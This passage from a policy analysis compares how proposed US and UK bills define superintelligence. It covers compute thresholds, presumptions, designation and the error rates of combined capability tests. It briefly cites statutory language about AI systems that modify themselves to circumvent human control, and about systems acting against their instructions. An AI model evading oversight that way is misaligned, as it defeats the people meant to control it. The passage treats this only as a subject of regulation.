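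The sponsors also want to punish anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the pause, which could remove the certainty that the compute threshold provides. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations stays under the threshold, but a prosecutor might call that circumvention. Punishing concealment, such as leaving part of the training out of the total, would be much clearer.

One solution is to reserve prison for acts that a person can recognise in advance. These could include training above the compute line without a charter, giving the department false test results, or continuing to run a system after a written order to stop. The department could still use the open definition of superintelligence to issue those orders. The order would give the developer notice, and the developer could challenge it in court before anyone faced a criminal charge.

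### Two other bills on superintelligence

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill numbered S. 2938, comes closer to the combination that proposals like Aguirre's target. Under its definition, AI is superintelligent only if it has, or someone can easily modify it to have, all three of the following:

- the ability to let software operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives;
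- the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- the potential to modify itself independently in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The first is a form of autonomy, and the second combines generality with intelligence. A model that answers any question better than an expert but does nothing until someone asks would exceed people in most domains, so it would probably fall under the Sanders and Casar ban. Under S. 2938, it would be superintelligent only if someone could easily make it autonomous and able to modify itself. A free scaffold might be enough to make it autonomous, which again raises the question of what "easily" means.

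However, the definition has almost no direct consequences. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced the bill, used the definition to tell a federal testing programme what to look for. Developers' duties depend instead on a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must take part in the programme and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request.

| | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
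|---|---|---|
| How many traits | All three | Superintelligence, or any one of six precursors |
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more |
| What the line triggers | Testing by the Department of Energy | A pause, then a charter |
| Use inside the company | Outside the definition of deployment | Covered |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation for companies |

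Vague definitions do little harm in S. 2938 because meeting one carries no penalty. For example, the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its developer told it to write 200 would qualify. Officials collecting incident data can ignore such a case, but a company facing a ban would have to take it seriously.

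S. 2938 also lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system to replace its compute threshold, but the new definition takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. This protects companies from sudden changes, but a deadlocked Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place until the programme ends, seven years after the Act takes effect.

Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, listed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate's commerce committee.

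Britain has a proposal closer to the Sanders and Casar bill. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK and "monitor and restrict" its precursors. Monitoring is a useful intermediate step because a regulator could require reports about a doubtful precursor without proving the system is illegal. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

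### Combining a number with a standard

Legislators can use a fixed threshold for ordinary cases and a standard for exceptions. Suppose a law restricts autonomous agents and sets the threshold at 100 irreversible actions a day without a person's prior approval. The table shows four ways to soften or extend that threshold.

| Form | Example | Who has to make the case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
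| Rebuttable presumption | An agent deletes 5,000 duplicate files a day, and its owner shows that no information is lost | The company | Favours companies that can afford experts |
| Anti-avoidance standard | A company splits the work between two agents that take 60 actions each, and the regulator counts them together | The regulator | Less certainty for companies near the line |
| Safe harbour | An agent can only save drafts, so its owner is exempt from the restrictions | The company | Companies may meet the conditions on paper only |
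| Designation | An agent takes five actions a day, each of which can cut off a district's electricity, and the regulator names it | The regulator | Comes after someone has built the agent |

The EU uses both a presumption and designation for models with systemic risk, and Aguirre's liability scheme relies on safe harbours. The forms also complement each other, because the presumption and safe harbour reduce false positives, while the anti-avoidance standard and designation reduce false negatives. If a law had only a presumption and a safe harbour, companies could exploit every exception, and the regulator would have no way to bring in systems that the rules wrongly missed.

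Presumptions are better suited to licences and civil duties than to crimes. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so they generally can't convict a developer by showing that its model crosses a numerical threshold and leaving the developer to prove that the model is harmless. Designation fits criminal law better because the owner knows the law covers a system once a regulator has named it and explained why. The law could then punish the owner for continuing to run the system, but not for having wrongly assumed before the designation that the law didn't cover it.

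The delay before designation could be serious for a frontier model. If a regulator needs six weeks to test a model and hear the company's reply, the company could use the model internally throughout. A law could let the regulator impose temporary restrictions while it decides, and make them expire after perhaps 60 days so that a slow regulator couldn't restrict a model indefinitely on suspicion alone.

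A regulator can also start with a standard and turn it into rules as it learns. It might first require "adequate supervision", then publish decisions about particular companies, and after a hundred decisions set a minimum rate at which supervisors must catch deliberately inserted errors. The early companies would pay more for advice, but the rule would be based on real cases. This order is riskier for a dangerous model, because the first case could be the one that does the damage, whereas a compute threshold, though crude, can apply immediately.

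### Requiring both properties or either one

A law on AI systems that are both autonomous and general also has to combine the results of two tests. Suppose each test detects 90 per cent of the systems that are strong in its property and clears 90 per cent of the rest. If the tests' errors are independent, the law would flag the following shares of systems.

| Rule | Strong in both | Strong in one | Strong in neither |
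|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both tests are positive | 81% | 9% | 1% |
| Flag if either test is positive | 99% | 91% | 19% |

How many systems each rule flags depends on how common systems strong in both properties are. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 systems are strong in both, 180 in one and 800 in neither. Requiring both results flags about 40 systems, of which 16 are strong in both. Accepting either result flags about 336, including nearly all 20. The second rule therefore finds about four more of the systems the law is aimed at, but wrongly flags about 290 more of the others. It is worth using only if missing a system the law is aimed at is at least 80 times as bad as wrongly flagging another system.

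That may well be true if flagging means registration, which requires a developer to fill in a few forms. It is much harder to justify if flagging means a ban. A law could use the either-test rule to select systems for closer assessment, and ban only those that the assessment confirms. If the assessment is right 95 per cent of the time, the two steps together catch about 19 of the 20 systems and wrongly ban about 16 others. Requiring both original tests catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly bans about 24 others. The two-step process is better on both counts, but at $50,000 per assessment it would cost nearly $17 million.

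These figures assume that the two tests err independently, which is unlikely. If they always erred on the same systems, either rule would catch 90 per cent of the systems strong in both properties and flag 10 per cent of those strong in neither, so the second test would add nothing. To make shared errors less likely, regulators should use different evaluators and different kinds of evidence for the two properties, such as permission records for autonomy and unfamiliar tasks for generality.

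The two American bills make opposite choices. S. 2938 requires all three of its traits, so a superintelligent system would escape the definition if testing missed any one of them. The Sanders and Casar bill requires only one of six precursors. If each of six independent tests wrongly flagged 10 per cent of systems, a system with none of the precursors would have a 47 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require each test to wrongly flag fewer than about one system in 118. No test of autonomy or generality has yet proved nearly that accurate.
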